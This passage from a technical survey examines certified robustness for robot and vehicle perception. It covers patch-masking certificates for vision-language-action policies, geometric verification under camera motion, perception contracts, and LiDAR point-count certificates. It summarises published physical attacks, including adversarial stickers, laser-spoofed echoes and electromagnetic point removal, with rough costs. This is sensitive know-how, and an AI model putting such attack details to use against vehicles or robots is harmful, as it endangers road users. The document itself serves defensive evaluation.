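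Lu and colleagues use α = 0.5, which makes τ roughly the median score. With 99 calibration runs, τ is the 50th smallest score, while α = 0.1 would give the 90th smallest. Here α is the share of attack-free runs that the check may reject, not the rate of wrong answers as in most uses of conformal methods, where 0.5 would be far too high. A smaller α would accept more runs, but it would also raise τ, which would let the attacker shift each movement further. Choosing 0.5 therefore gives a tighter certificate, but the check may reject up to half of the attack-free runs. The choice of α does not affect whether the masks cover the sticker.

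### Accepting a movement

CertVLA assumes that the attacker controls one region of at most 38 by 38 pixels in each camera image and can fill it with anything. The covering masks guarantee that at least one mask hides the whole region. At each query, CertVLA then works as follows:

1. It blanks the region under mask i and computes the movement A_i, called the anchor.
2. It adds each second mask j in turn and computes A_ij.
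3. If every distance d(A_ij, A_i) is at most τ · Q(i, j), the robot carries out A_i, and the query counts as certified.
4. If a distance is too large, CertVLA moves on to the next anchor. If no anchor passes, the robot carries out the one with the lowest score found so far, and the query counts as uncertified.

Suppose an anchor i passes, and let j* be a mask that hides the whole sticker. The check included the pair (i, j*), and the image under both masks contains none of the attacker's pixels. A_ij* therefore equals the policy's prediction for the same scene without the attack, under the same two masks. The movement the robot carries out differs from A_ij* by at most τ · Q(i, j*). This bound holds for every sticker pattern, even if the attacker knows the masks and the tolerance.

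This proves consistency with a prediction made after the attack has been erased. The anchor image may still show the sticker, because mask i can leave it visible as long as the sticker's influence on the movement stays within the tolerance. The prediction made without the attack may also be poor, since a pair of 75-by-75-pixel masks can blank 22% of a 224-by-224-pixel image, possibly including the cup.

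### From one movement to a finished task

A run is certified only if every query in it is certified. The sticker may be in a different place at each query. Lu and colleagues prove that each chunk in a certified run is consistent with an attack-erased prediction made from the state the robot actually reached. They do not compare the run with the one that would have happened without the attack.

The attacker can therefore still push each movement by up to the tolerance, in whichever direction does the most harm. Wu and colleagues found that errors caused by a patch were much harder to recover from than random errors of the same size, which shows that direction matters. However, their patch did not have to pass a consistency check, and errors small enough to pass one may be easier to correct.

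To guarantee task success, Lu and colleagues must also assume that, for the given task, policy and environment, a run always succeeds if each movement is consistent with some prediction from a doubly masked image in which the attack is erased. A certified run then succeeds more or less by definition. PatchCleanser's corresponding assumption is easy to test because it concerns 325 masked versions of one image with a known label, but this one concerns every state the robot could reach through any sequence of permitted deviations, so no finite set of trials can confirm it.

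However, a single run that passes every check and still fails would refute it for that task. The certified rates that Lu and colleagues publish count only runs that passed every check and succeeded, so readers cannot tell from them how often runs passed every check but failed.

### Certified rates under the attacks tried

Lu and colleagues tested four policies in simulation against published patch and texture attacks. A texture attack recolours an object in the scene instead of adding a sticker. π0.5 is the successor to π0. Lu and colleagues retrained the OpenVLA version on doubly masked images. The table shows averages over LIBERO's four task groups.

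| Policy | Patch: success | Patch: certified | Texture: success | Texture: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained | 94% | 82.5% | 70.25% | 56.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94% | 94% | 78% | 76.75% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.75% | 84% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.75% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

Every successful run of OpenVLA-OFT under patches was certified. For π0, more than a quarter of the successful runs contained at least one query that failed the check. The averages combine task groups with very different results. On one, π0 succeeded in 82% of runs under patches, but only 36% were certified.

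CertVLA's certified rate is the share of attacked runs that succeeded with every query certified, so it is not comparable to PatchCleanser's rates, which are floors on accuracy under any attack. Each of CertVLA's certificates is valid for any sticker pattern, but the number of fully certified runs depends on the pattern. The 94% describes the attacks that Lu and colleagues tried, and a sticker designed to fail the check more often could lower it.

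A floor for a single query is possible if every anchor passes on the clean image, because some anchor's mask hides any allowed sticker, and that anchor still passes. CertVLA's calibration doesn't guarantee this floor, since it requires only that some anchor passes on a clean image, and the sticker may lie outside that anchor's mask. A floor for a whole run is much harder to establish, because the attacker's small influence on each movement also changes the state from which the next query starts.

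The 94% is also surprising given α = 0.5. If the tested runs resembled the calibration runs and scores were rarely tied, only about half of clean runs should pass. Attacked runs should not pass more often, since a sticker tends to make the masked predictions disagree. The check was apparently much easier to pass on the tested runs than on the calibration runs. This does not contradict the guarantee, which is a minimum, but it means that α is a poor guide to how strict the check was in practice. To judge that, a user would need to know how many centimetres the tolerance τ · Q allows.

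On a real robot, Lu and colleagues ran π0.5 on a pick-and-place task ten times per condition. It succeeded nine times without a patch, four times with a printed patch, and six times with the patch and the CertVLA defence. Three of those six runs were certified. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rates under attack are about 12–74% without the defence and 26–88% with it, so the improvement of two runs could easily be due to chance.

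### Forcing uncertified steps

An attacker who cannot steer the robot within the tolerance can try to make every anchor fail. The robot then carries out the fallback movement, which the theorem does not cover, and a single such query voids the certificate for the whole run. The choice of fallback may also help the attacker. CertVLA stops checking each anchor at its first failure and, if all of them fail, picks the one with the lowest score at that point. It can therefore pick an anchor that still shows the sticker because that anchor narrowly failed on an early mask, even if a later mask would have revealed a huge difference.

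The robot could instead stop at the first uncertified query. Its success rate would then equal the certified rate, so under the patches tested π0 would drop from 83.5% to 61.75%. The real arm would have succeeded in three of ten trials, one fewer than with no defence. Under the calibration rule, the robot might also stop in up to half of runs with no attacker present. Stopping prevents the attacker from choosing the robot's movements, but the attacker can still make the task fail.

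Forcing failures also delays the robot. With 25 masks, the procedure runs the policy 27 times if the first anchor passes and up to 651 times if none does.

### How large a sticker looks

The argument depends on the sticker fitting into 38 by 38 pixels. An object of width w at distance z from a camera spans about f · w / z pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels of the image the policy receives. With f = 300, a 10 cm sticker spans 38 pixels at about 0.8 m, 60 at 0.5 m and 150 at 0.2 m. To fit, the 18 cm patch that defeated OpenVLA would have to be at least 1.4 m from the camera, and Liu and colleagues' 25 cm patch about 2 m.

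A fixed camera can be mounted far enough away to keep a sticker small in the image, but many robots, including the one in Lu and colleagues' test, also have a wrist camera that moves close to whatever the robot grasps. If a cup stands on a 10 cm sticker, the sticker fills two-thirds of the image's width when the wrist camera is 20 cm away. No mask can then hide the sticker and still leave the policy enough to see, so the assumption that the sticker stays small in the image fails just as the gripper is about to close.

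A sticker visible to both cameras appears at a different place in each image. The proof requires a mask that erases it from both images, and 25 mask positions per image make 625 combinations.

Assuming a larger sticker requires more computation. To cover a 60-pixel sticker with the same 75-pixel masks, the masks must be 16 pixels apart, which takes 121 of them and up to about 14,800 runs of the policy per query. Larger masks would need fewer runs, but Lu and colleagues found that success and certified rates both fell as either the masks or the assumed sticker grew.

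CertVLA cannot detect when a sticker is too large. If part of the sticker stays visible under every pair of masks and still controls the policy, all the predictions may agree, and the query then receives an invalid certificate. A pattern like Han and colleagues', which drives the arm towards one fixed movement, could produce this agreement.

Altered textures pose a similar problem because they can cover an object's entire visible surface. An 8 cm mug fits into 38 pixels only when the camera is at least about 0.63 m away, and a mask that erases the mug's texture also hides the mug. This may partly explain why the two OpenVLA policies succeeded in only 37% and 40% of runs under texture attacks on the longest tasks.

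### A claimed limit for every policy

A policy would need no masks if stickers and pixel changes could not disturb it. In May 2026 Tai argued that such robustness always requires giving up some capability, citing as proof his limit on the sum of capability (information about the expert's action) and robustness (roughly, information that survives an attack).

The proof adds two separate upper bounds. Capability cannot exceed the information in the expert's action, which is 25 to 27 nats on LIBERO, and robustness cannot exceed the information that the altered image retains about the original. Tai does not show that approaching one bound moves the policy away from the other, which he would need to do to prove a trade-off. One of his own examples reaches both bounds at once. In it, the correct action is a copy of the input, the policy copies its input, and the attacker adds noise that does not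 depend on the image.

The theorem does not even rule out a perfect policy, one that always chooses the expert's action and whose choice no attack can change. Such a policy's capability and robustness are each at most 27 nats, so their sum is at most about 55. Even Tai's tighter budget for OpenVLA's image encoder, 86 to 142 nats, is larger than that. He also found no violation of the inequality in 308 settings, but a correct proof already guarantees that.

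Tai calculated these budgets for small changes to every pixel. Stickers would loosen the limit further, because a 38-pixel sticker leaves 97% of the image untouched, so the altered image retains almost all the information in the original.

Experiments therefore have to settle whether robustness reduces capability, and their results differ. Tai reports that retraining on attacked images typically recovers 10 to 50% of the lost robustness and lowers accuracy on clean inputs by 5 to 15%. Wu and colleagues found almost no loss. On LIBERO's longest tasks, their policies retrained on patched images succeeded in 90 to 93% of unattacked runs, compared with 93% before retraining, though Wu and colleagues tested each policy on only 30 runs.

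## Camera movement and scene geometry

CertVLA's proof stops applying when the wrist camera comes so close to a sticker that no mask can hide it. Like the other image certificates so far, it limits changes to pixels and does not account for the camera's position. Other methods limit how far the camera or an object moves, calculate which images such movements can produce, and bound the network's output for those images. Researchers have applied them to a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible and to simulated controllers for three standard tasks: CartPole, Pendulum (swinging a rod upright) and Acrobot (swinging up an arm made of two links).

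### A one-degree turn

If a camera has a focal length of 300 pixels, turning it by 1° shifts the middle of the picture by 300 × tan 1°, or about 5 pixels. Where white paint meets dark asphalt, this changes some pixels from nearly black (0) to nearly white (1). An ℓ∞ limit that includes the shifted picture must therefore be close to 1, so the perturbation set contains almost every possible image, including pure noise. A useful classifier cannot give the same answer for all of these images, so it cannot be certified over this set.

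A pixel-norm bound wide enough to include the rotated images ignores the relation between their pixels, which are all determined by a single number, the angle. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) raise this objection in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, as do Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*.

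The objection concerns only the perturbation set, and both groups keep the verifiers. They give each pixel a lower and an upper bound of the form a + bκ, where κ is the angle or distance the camera moves. Since κ is the same for all pixels, the verifier can exclude most combinations of pixel values that no single movement produces. Linear relaxation had the same advantage over plain intervals in the two-ReLU example. Ladner and colleagues report on a verification competition whose indoor-image task also turns small camera movements into bounds on pixels.

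### From a movement to pixel bounds

Durand and colleagues start from one photograph of a flat surface, such as a runway or a road sign. When the camera moves, the picture of a flat surface changes by a homography, a mapping that keeps straight lines straight:

H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹.

K holds the focal length and the image centre, R and t are the camera's rotation and shift, n is the direction perpendicular to the surface, and d is the distance to the surface. Applying the inverse of H to a pixel in the new picture gives the matching point in the original photograph, and the pixel's value is a weighted average of the four pixels around that point.

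As the angle grows, this point slides across the photograph, and the pixel may go from black to white to grey. The verifier needs one straight line below the curve of pixel brightness against angle and another above it. For the lower line, Durand and colleagues sample the curve at several angles and fit a line under the samples. The curve could still dip below the line between samples, so they calculate how fast the gap between line and curve can change. Suppose the line touches the curve at 0° and 1°, and the gap changes by at most 0.4 per degree. Then the curve can dip at most 0.2 below the line, at 0.5°. If a sample there shows a dip of only 0.05, the limit for each half falls to 0.125. They keep splitting until the limit is within 0.01 of the largest dip they have found, then lower the line by that limit so that it stays below the curve at every angle.

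Motion blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours along the direction of the shake. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* makes these weights depend linearly on the strength of the blur. For a shake of three pixels, for example, the weights could go from (0, 1, 0) at no blur to (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) at full blur. Every pixel of the blurred picture is exactly linear in the strength, so no fitted lines are needed, and one extra linear layer in front of the network represents the whole perturbation set.

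### Runways, digits and road signs

The runway classifier detects whether the runway is visible in a picture taken during the approach, to help the pilot decide whether to land or go around. Its developers did not train it for robustness. Durand and colleagues certified 16% of test images for camera translations of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°.

These movements have very different effects on the image. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, 500 m from the runway, a sideways shift of 10 cm moves the runway by 0.2 pixels in the image, while a turn of 1° moves everything by about 17 pixels. An aircraft on approach often turns by more than 1°. If the test images were taken from similar distances, the 16% is the more worrying figure, because a shift of a fraction of a pixel should not affect a classifier.

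The other 84% are not proven failures, because the bounds given to the verifier, VENUS, include some images that no camera movement produces. VENUS is exact for the bounds it receives.

Durand and colleagues also tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images each. The table shows the share of images certified for rotations of up to 5°.

| Rotation | Handwritten digits | Small photographs | Road signs |
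|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (nodding) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 25% | 7% | 0% |

Roll only rotates the picture in its own plane, and developers often include rotated pictures in the training data. Pitch and yaw change the perspective, and training data rarely covers such changes. For digits, the rate for yaw was 76% at 1° and zero at 10°. On the road signs, 178 verification runs reached the time limit, so some of those results may reflect the verifier's limits rather than the networks' robustness.

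The proofs assume a flat scene with nothing in front of it. This matters when the camera translates but not when it only rotates, because rotating on the spot never reveals anything that was hidden behind something else. Rotation does bring new parts of the scene into the edge of the picture, and Durand and colleagues fill this border with black. For photographs and a yaw of up to 2.5°, the certified rate was 34% with a black border and 42% with a mirrored one. The certificates therefore cover warped copies of one photograph, not the pictures a turned camera would take.

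Randomized smoothing can certify robustness in scenes that are not flat if the defender has a point cloud. A point cloud is a set of measured 3D points from which software can draw the scene from other positions. In *Pixel-Wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness Against Camera Motion Perturbations*, Hu et al. (2024) reached about 80% certified accuracy using only 30% of the projected images, and extended the method to a point cloud from a single frame.

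### Training a robot policy for a shifted camera

Fixed cameras on robots drift as mounts loosen and warm up. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how camera shifts of up to 1° and 1 mm along each axis affect a robot arm's commands. Bounds on the image would be useless after passing through the policy's large image encoder, so Huang and colleagues freeze the encoder, compress its output to 32 numbers, and compute bounds only through the small network that turns these numbers into movements. During training, they penalise the width of the resulting range of movements.

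They tested the method on a LIBERO task in which the arm puts a bowl into a drawer and closes it. They drew a random camera shift for each of 200 starting positions and used conformal calibration, as CertVLA does, to bound the largest change in any movement coordinate with 99% probability. The median bound over three training runs was 0.111 for the policy trained with the penalty and 0.191 for the one trained without it, in the units of the policy's commands. Both versions succeeded in at least 85% of runs, with and without a shifted camera. But on the full set of ten tasks, the penalised policy reached 85% on only three, and a policy trained on ordinary altered images reached it on one.

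The 99% applies to random camera shifts. An attacker who moves the camera to the worst position within the same limits could cause a larger change. Huang and colleagues can't rule this out because they measured how far camera shifts move the 32 numbers but did not prove a bound. They describe a deterministic link between camera shifts and those numbers as the step towards an end-to-end guarantee.

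### Following a picture round the loop

None of these certificates shows where the machine goes next. Estornell and colleagues' method does, provided that someone can describe how the picture depends on the state. Take Acrobot, and suppose the upper link's angle is somewhere between 45° and 50° and the lower link's between 10° and 13°. The method then takes five steps:

1. It splits the picture into a background and two links. Each link has a mask, which gives the share α of each pixel that the link covers.
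2. It bounds each link's colours and mask separately. The upper link rotates about a fixed point, while the lower one rotates and also travels with the end of the upper one.
3. It puts the picture back together. With a single link, a pixel's value is (1 − α) × background + α × link. If a black link on a white background covers between 20% and 60% of a pixel, the value lies between 0.4 and 0.8.
4. It passes the pixel bounds through the controller's network with CROWN, which gives a range of possible actions.
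5. It combines the range of states and the range of actions in the equations of motion. This gives a range of next states, from which the next round starts.

Earlier geometric methods applied one movement to the whole image, so they couldn't describe two links that swing in different directions. Estornell and colleagues report that no earlier method gave a true outer bound for even one step of CartPole or Acrobot.

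The controllers are six-layer networks that act on colour pictures of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At that size, bounding the picture for one step took 4 s for Pendulum, 17 s for CartPole and 26 s for Acrobot. At 25 by 25 pixels it took between 0.4 and 5 s. All the trajectories that Estornell and colleagues sampled stayed inside the bounds. The bounds grew looser at every step, most of all for Acrobot's lower link, but remained useful for several steps. They were also looser for larger pictures, but each picture size has its own controller, so the cause may be either the larger picture or a less predictable controller.

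The method gives guarantees for only several steps of tasks that last hundreds, so it does not prove that the pole stays up for a whole run. The verifier also needs the equations of motion and a scene that divides neatly into objects, which is why Estornell and colleagues recommend the method for controllers trained in simulation.

### Where the picture model comes from

In a simulator, a program draws the image from the state, so the mapping from state to image is known exactly. Real cameras have no such program. One substitute is a learned image generator, which the taxiing task in the verification competition uses. Estornell and colleagues object that the resulting set of images is not guaranteed to contain the real ones, because nobody knows how much the generator's output differs from what the camera would record.

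*veriFIRE* (2026), a study of an industrial wildfire detector, shows the problem in a mild form. The sensor's manufacturer has a formula for how the optics blur a distant fire, but it contains operations that current verifiers cannot handle. The researchers therefore trained a second network, the generator, to imitate the formula from four inputs: the fire's two offsets, its intensity and the width of the blur. They placed the generated fire into a background picture and verified the generator and the detector as one network. They checked the imitation error on held-out data and consider it negligible beside the sensor's noise, but no proof bounds it for other inputs. They could measure this error because they had an exact formula to compare with, which is not available for a generator trained on photographs of a runway.

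Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, do without a model of the picture. They assume only that the error of the position estimate changes gradually as the vehicle moves away from places where its training pictures were taken. If the error at a training position is at most R₀ and grows by at most S per metre, then

error ≤ R₀ + S × distance to the nearest training position.

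With R₀ = 0.1 m and S = 0.2, the error 1 m away is at most 0.3 m.

The argument is circular so far. The error stays small only if the vehicle stays near the training positions, and the vehicle stays there only if the error is small. Robust control theory supplies the second half:

distance ≤ a + Φ × error,

where a is the distance from the training positions without any estimation error, and Φ measures how strongly the controller reacts to errors. Putting one inequality into the other gives

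distance ≤ (a + Φ R₀) / (1 − S Φ).

For a = 0.5 m and Φ = 2, the vehicle stays within 1.17 m of its training positions, and the error never exceeds 0.33 m. The result requires S × Φ to be below 1 and the growth rate S to hold at least as far out as the vehicle strays. Dean and colleagues therefore design the controller to keep Φ small. They also show that, for a certain class of systems, if the limit on Φ is any looser, some error pattern with growth rate S makes the system unstable.

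The weak point is S, which they estimate from many extra pictures around each training position. They prove that the largest growth rate in this sample, plus a margin, is a valid upper limit, but the size of the margin depends on another smoothness assumption. The number of extra pictures grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

The tests used a driving simulator and synthetic pictures of a moving circle. Controllers designed with the condition kept the vehicle near the training positions, while standard controllers let it drift away until the position estimates failed and control was lost. The tests and the theorem both use a linear vehicle model, which only approximates a real car.

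Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, point out that any fixed error bound from familiar data can fail on unfamiliar input. They replace it with a margin that grows when the network appears unsure, for instance when five copies with different training histories disagree. The margin is the network's uncertainty score multiplied by the largest ratio of true error to score in the calibration data. If that ratio is 0.2 m and a new picture scores 3, the safety filter allows for an error of 0.6 m. In simulation, this kept a racing car with LiDAR and a four-legged robot with a camera safe, but the ratio may be different for pictures unlike the calibration data. An attacker could also search for a picture with a large error and a low score, much as Trinh and colleagues optimised an attack against their own plan check.

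### Perception contracts

A perception contract generalises the braking car's 3 m limit on reading errors. For each true state x, the contract M(x) is the set of estimates that the perception software may return, and it has to meet two conditions:

- **Correctness:** from any state in a safe set R, any estimate in M(x) leads the controller to an action that keeps the next state in R.
- **Conformance:** in every listed environment, such as fog or rain, the software's estimate really lies in M(x).

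The proof of the braking rule covers only correctness. Conformance is harder to establish, and researchers have usually relied on testing for it because no one can formally describe how a large network responds to fog.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use the contract while the car drives to work out which true states could have produced a given estimate, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. If the camera's estimate is 30 m and the contract allows errors of 3 m, the car behaves as though the obstacle were 27 m away. They prove that the car stays in R if the set of possible states contains the true state and if an action that is safe for a riskier state is also safe for every less risky one.

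The assumption about riskier states works for braking but not for steering, because opposite edges of the lane require opposite turns. GUARDIAN's small-set assumption explicitly excludes this case. Miao and colleagues combine the risks of colliding and of leaving the lane into one score, with weights they chose by trial.

The experiments simulated a car following another one in the CARLA driving simulator, with three road shapes, six weather conditions and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 combinations were safe. When two learned networks detected the lane and the car ahead, only the nine combinations in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened those runs by 2.8% on average. In the 12 that remained unsafe, the true state had fallen outside the set of possible states that the software computed.

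A second network, trained on 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates, produces that set. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so the theorem's main assumption failed for about one observation in eleven. A single miss may not cause a crash, but the guarantee holds only if the set always contains the true state.

### Repainted and covered surfaces

A geometric certificate may cover some attacks, such as knocking a camera out of line or twisting a road sign by a few degrees. It would not cover painting the sign, because every picture in Durand and colleagues' perturbation set is a warped copy of the original photograph. If the photograph already shows a sticker, a certificate would prove only that the network's answer, right or wrong, stays the same from nearby viewpoints.

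Dean and colleagues assume that each state produces the same image each time, apart from minor noise. If someone repaints a wall beside the road, the error at the nearby training positions may no longer be below R₀, and the system would not detect the change. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to list the environmental factors that matter, such as light, rain and fog. The experts could add stickers to the list, but the contract would then have to hold for every pattern an attacker might print, and simulated drives past sample patterns cannot prove that.

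Estornell and colleagues' formula includes the colours of each object, so it could represent an attacker who repaints them. One could let those colours range from black to white and run the same verifier. For Acrobot this would prove nothing, even with a better verifier, because a link painted the same colour as the background disappears. The picture is then the same at every angle of the link, and a controller that receives only the picture has no information about where its arm is.

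## LiDAR: counting altered points

Repainting an object hides it from a camera far more easily than from a LiDAR, which measures distance with its own laser pulses. But a LiDAR cannot reliably distinguish its own echoes from an attacker's, so an attacker can forge echoes or mask real ones. The main certificates for LiDAR data assume a limit on how many points the attacker alters. On standard benchmarks they hold for most objects when the attacker alters 30 to 100 points, but attackers in experiments have altered more than 16,000.

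### From laser pulses to a set of points

A LiDAR measures distance by timing the reflection of a short laser pulse and multiplying half the travel time by the speed of light. A timing error of one nanosecond shifts the distance by 15 cm. Most attack experiments use the Velodyne VLP-16, which *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes in detail. Its 16 lasers are spaced 2° apart vertically and fire one after another while the unit spins. At ten revolutions a second, it sends out about 29,000 pulses per revolution. Each echo becomes a point with three coordinates and a brightness, and these points form the point cloud.

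The norms that measure changes to images do not suit this data. A point cloud has no fixed size, so if an attacker adds a point, there is no original value to subtract from it. A forged echo can also place a point tens of metres from the real surface, and a limit on distance that allowed this would allow almost any cloud. The number of altered points is a more natural measure, because it depends on how many echoes the attacker's equipment can forge or suppress. The two best-known certificates define the size of an attack as

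d(P, P′) = max(|P|, |P′|) − |P ∩ P′|,

where P is the original cloud, P′ the altered one, |P| the number of points in P, and P ∩ P′ the set of points that appear in both. If an attacker adds 5 points to a cloud of 100, the size is 105 − 100 = 5. Removing or moving 5 points gives 100 − 95 = 5.

### Voting over random subsets

Suppose an attacker moves 30 of an object's 2,048 points. If a classifier receives only 16 points picked at random, there is a 79% chance that none of them was moved. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) bases its certificate on this kind of random sampling. It draws 10,000 random subsets of k points, classifies each one, and returns the most frequent label.

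The attack can change the answer only for subsets that contain a moved point, which are 21% of all subsets. In the worst case, all of these used to vote for the right label and now vote for the runner-up, so the right label's lead shrinks by 42 percentage points. The answer is therefore certified if the lead was larger than that. For r moved points out of n, the condition is

lead > 2 × (1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)),

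where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k points from n. If the attacker only deletes points, half this lead is enough, because the affected subsets disappear and cannot vote for the runner-up. Liu and colleagues prove that no better bound exists without further knowledge of the classifier.

The 10,000 subsets are a small sample of all possible ones, so the lead is an estimate, and each certificate has up to a 0.01% chance of being wrong.

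Liu and colleagues tested the method on ModelNet40, a collection of computer-drawn objects in 40 categories. With subsets of 16 points, the certified rate was 69.7% when an attacker could move any 30 points. An actual attack of that size made an undefended network misclassify every object. If the attacker only deleted points, the certified rate was 73.4% for 50 points and 53.5% for 150. Randomized smoothing could not certify any object at 30 moved points, because one point can move seven times the standard deviation of the noise.

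Smaller subsets are less likely to contain an altered point but are harder to classify. With 16 points per subset, even a unanimous vote cannot be certified once the attacker moves 87 points, because more than half of the subsets then contain at least one altered point.

### Voting over fixed groups

In PointGuard, a single altered point can appear in many subsets. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using a hash function to assign each point to exactly one of 400 groups. The hash function is a fixed formula that turns the point's coordinates into a number that looks random. A classifier labels each non-empty group, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

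Adding or deleting a point affects one group, while moving a point affects up to two, the one it leaves and the one it enters. The table shows the worst outcome of each attack when nine groups vote 7 to 2 for "car" over "pedestrian".

| Altered points | Votes if points are added | Votes if points are moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 2 | 7 to 2 |
| 1 | 6 to 3 | 5 to 4 |
| 2 | 5 to 4 | 3 to 6 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 1 to 8 |

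"Car" survives any two added points or any one moved point. In general, each affected group reduces the lead by at most two votes, so the certified number of altered points is

t = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / (2τ), rounded down,

with τ = 1 if the attacker only adds or only deletes points and τ = 2 otherwise. Ties go to the label that comes first in a fixed list. If the runner-up comes first, the winner's lead counts as one vote smaller. With a vote of 6 to 2, "car" therefore withstands two added points if it comes first and one if "pedestrian" does.

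The formula involves no sampling, so the certificate is never wrong by chance. It also holds if the attacker knows the hash function and picks coordinates that send each false point to a particular group.

On ModelNet40 clouds with 10,000 points, PointCert certified 79% of objects when an attacker could alter any 50 points arbitrarily, and the same share when the attacker could only add 100 points. PointGuard certified none at 50 altered points, but that result depends on its subset size. Zhang and colleagues used subsets of 256 points so that both methods were about equally accurate without an attack. At that size, 73% of subsets contain at least one of the 50 altered points. With much smaller subsets, PointGuard tolerates more altered points but recognises fewer clean objects.

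Even a unanimous vote of 400 groups certifies at most 200 added points, or 100 if the attacker can also move points. More groups would raise this limit, but each group would contain fewer points and be harder to classify. PointCert also takes up to half a second per object, while a spinning LiDAR typically produces a new scan every tenth of a second.

### Small shifts of every point

An attacker may also shift every point slightly. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used electromagnetic interference to cause distance errors of about 10 cm. PointCert cannot certify anything against such an attack, because every point counts as altered and even a shift of a millimetre can move a point to a different group.

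Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, certify objects against this kind of attack when each point moves a limited distance and the number of points stays fixed. Their method describes the object's shape as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, sorts the points into overlapping slices according to the pattern each contributes to most, and takes a vote among the slices. A point's slice changes only gradually as the point moves. Since the attack reaches every slice, the proof must ensure that most slices keep their label when their points shift, as well as count the votes. Bound propagation can also certify small shifts, but *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) applies it to small networks, one of which receives only 16 points.

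Small shifts in the points appear to be the least harmful LiDAR attack. In Jin and colleagues' simulation, five vehicle detectors kept at least 92% of their precision when every distance had a random error of up to 10 cm. Adding and removing points does far more damage.

### What attackers have achieved

In 2019, Cao and colleagues used a laser to create about 100 false points, about 60 of them reliably. They tested the attack on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Points placed without regard to Apollo's neural network never produced a fake obstacle. When the researchers optimised the positions against the network, Apollo detected a fake obstacle about 5 m ahead in roughly 75% of cases.

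Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, increased the number of false points an attacker can stably inject to 200. With 60 points and no knowledge of the networks, they made three types of detector see a nonexistent car about 80% of the time. A real car at the same distance produces about 2,000 points, but the detectors had learned that cars partly hidden behind other cars produce few.

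Later laser attacks were much stronger. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) cites one that controls 99% of the points within 83°, or about 7,000 points. Jin and colleagues put the limit for laser attacks at 3,000 points, but they assume a laser reaches less than 35° of the scan. At 29,000 pulses per revolution, the difference in angle explains the difference between the two figures. Jin and colleagues' own electromagnetic attack created over 16,000 false points, more than half the points the sensor can record in one revolution.

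| Attack | False points per scan | Horizontal range |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, 2019 | about 60 reliable | 8° |
| Laser, 2020 | up to 200 | 10° |
| Laser, cited in 2025 | about 7,000 | 83° |
| Electromagnetic, 2024 | over 16,000 | almost 360° |

PointCert's certificate for 100 added points would have covered the 2019 attack. PointCert can certify at most 200 added points, the number used in the 2020 attack, and only for objects on which all 400 groups agree. The two later attacks used 35 and 80 times that many.

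This comparison makes the certificates look stronger than they would be on a road, where objects have far fewer points than the benchmark objects. A car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, seen from behind at 20 m, reflects about 50 of the VLP-16's pulses. At most 50 groups can vote, so even if all the groups agree, PointCert can certify robustness to at most 25 added points, fewer than the 60 in the 2019 attack.

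Attackers can also remove points. According to *SLAMSpoof*, the strongest laser attack removes almost all points within 80°. Jin and colleagues' interference erased every point on two of the five sensors they tested and some points on the other three. It also hid a car from a detector at distances of up to 5.5 m. When the attacker followed or waited beside a car moving at under 10 km/h, the target was missing in more than 80% of the frames. Two of the sensors shut down when the antenna was within 30 to 50 cm and stayed off until someone restarted them. On the VLP-16, the equipment cost about $170 for everything except adding points, which cost about $2,300.

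Jamming, a related attack, floods the sensor with laser pulses so that nearly every measured distance becomes random. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) notes that attacks powerful enough to hide a whole sector are inefficient and can overheat the attacker's equipment. Jin and colleagues' interference works only within a few metres, while laser attacks reach more than 30 m but need precise aim.

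If an attack removes all of an object's points, no certificate is possible, because the classifier receives nothing to classify.

### What the physics rules out

PointGuard and PointCert let the attacker place points anywhere, but real attackers have less freedom. A LiDAR typically keeps only the strongest echo of each pulse, so a forged echo replaces the real one and the total number of points cannot exceed the number of pulses. The beam directions are also fixed, so the attacker can choose only how far away a forged point appears.

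If PointCert grouped points by beam direction instead of by coordinates, a point that moved along its beam would stay in the same group. Each forged or suppressed echo would then affect only one group, and the ceiling for mixed attacks would rise from 100 to 200 points. The later attacks alter far more points than that.

The attacker's limited horizontal range was once the strongest constraint, but that range has grown from 8° to almost the full circle. Sun and colleagues rely instead on the fact that a solid object blocks the laser. Their defence checks whether beams have passed through the space a detected car supposedly fills, and whether points lie behind it. This reduced the success rate of fake cars from about 80% to 5.5%, and a detector redesigned around the same principle reduced it to 2.3%. These are test results against an attacker with at most 200 points. Someone who controls every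 echo across 83° could probably fake a complete car with no suspicious gaps.

Newer sensors make it harder to place false points. In *Navigating Threats*, Guesmi and Shafique (2024) list sensors that randomise the timing of their pulses, as most newer models do, or code them with a recognisable pattern. Neither feature reliably prevents the removal of real points. All five sensors that Jin and colleagues tested lost points, including four with random timing. Three of those four also coded their pulses, and they lost only some of their points.

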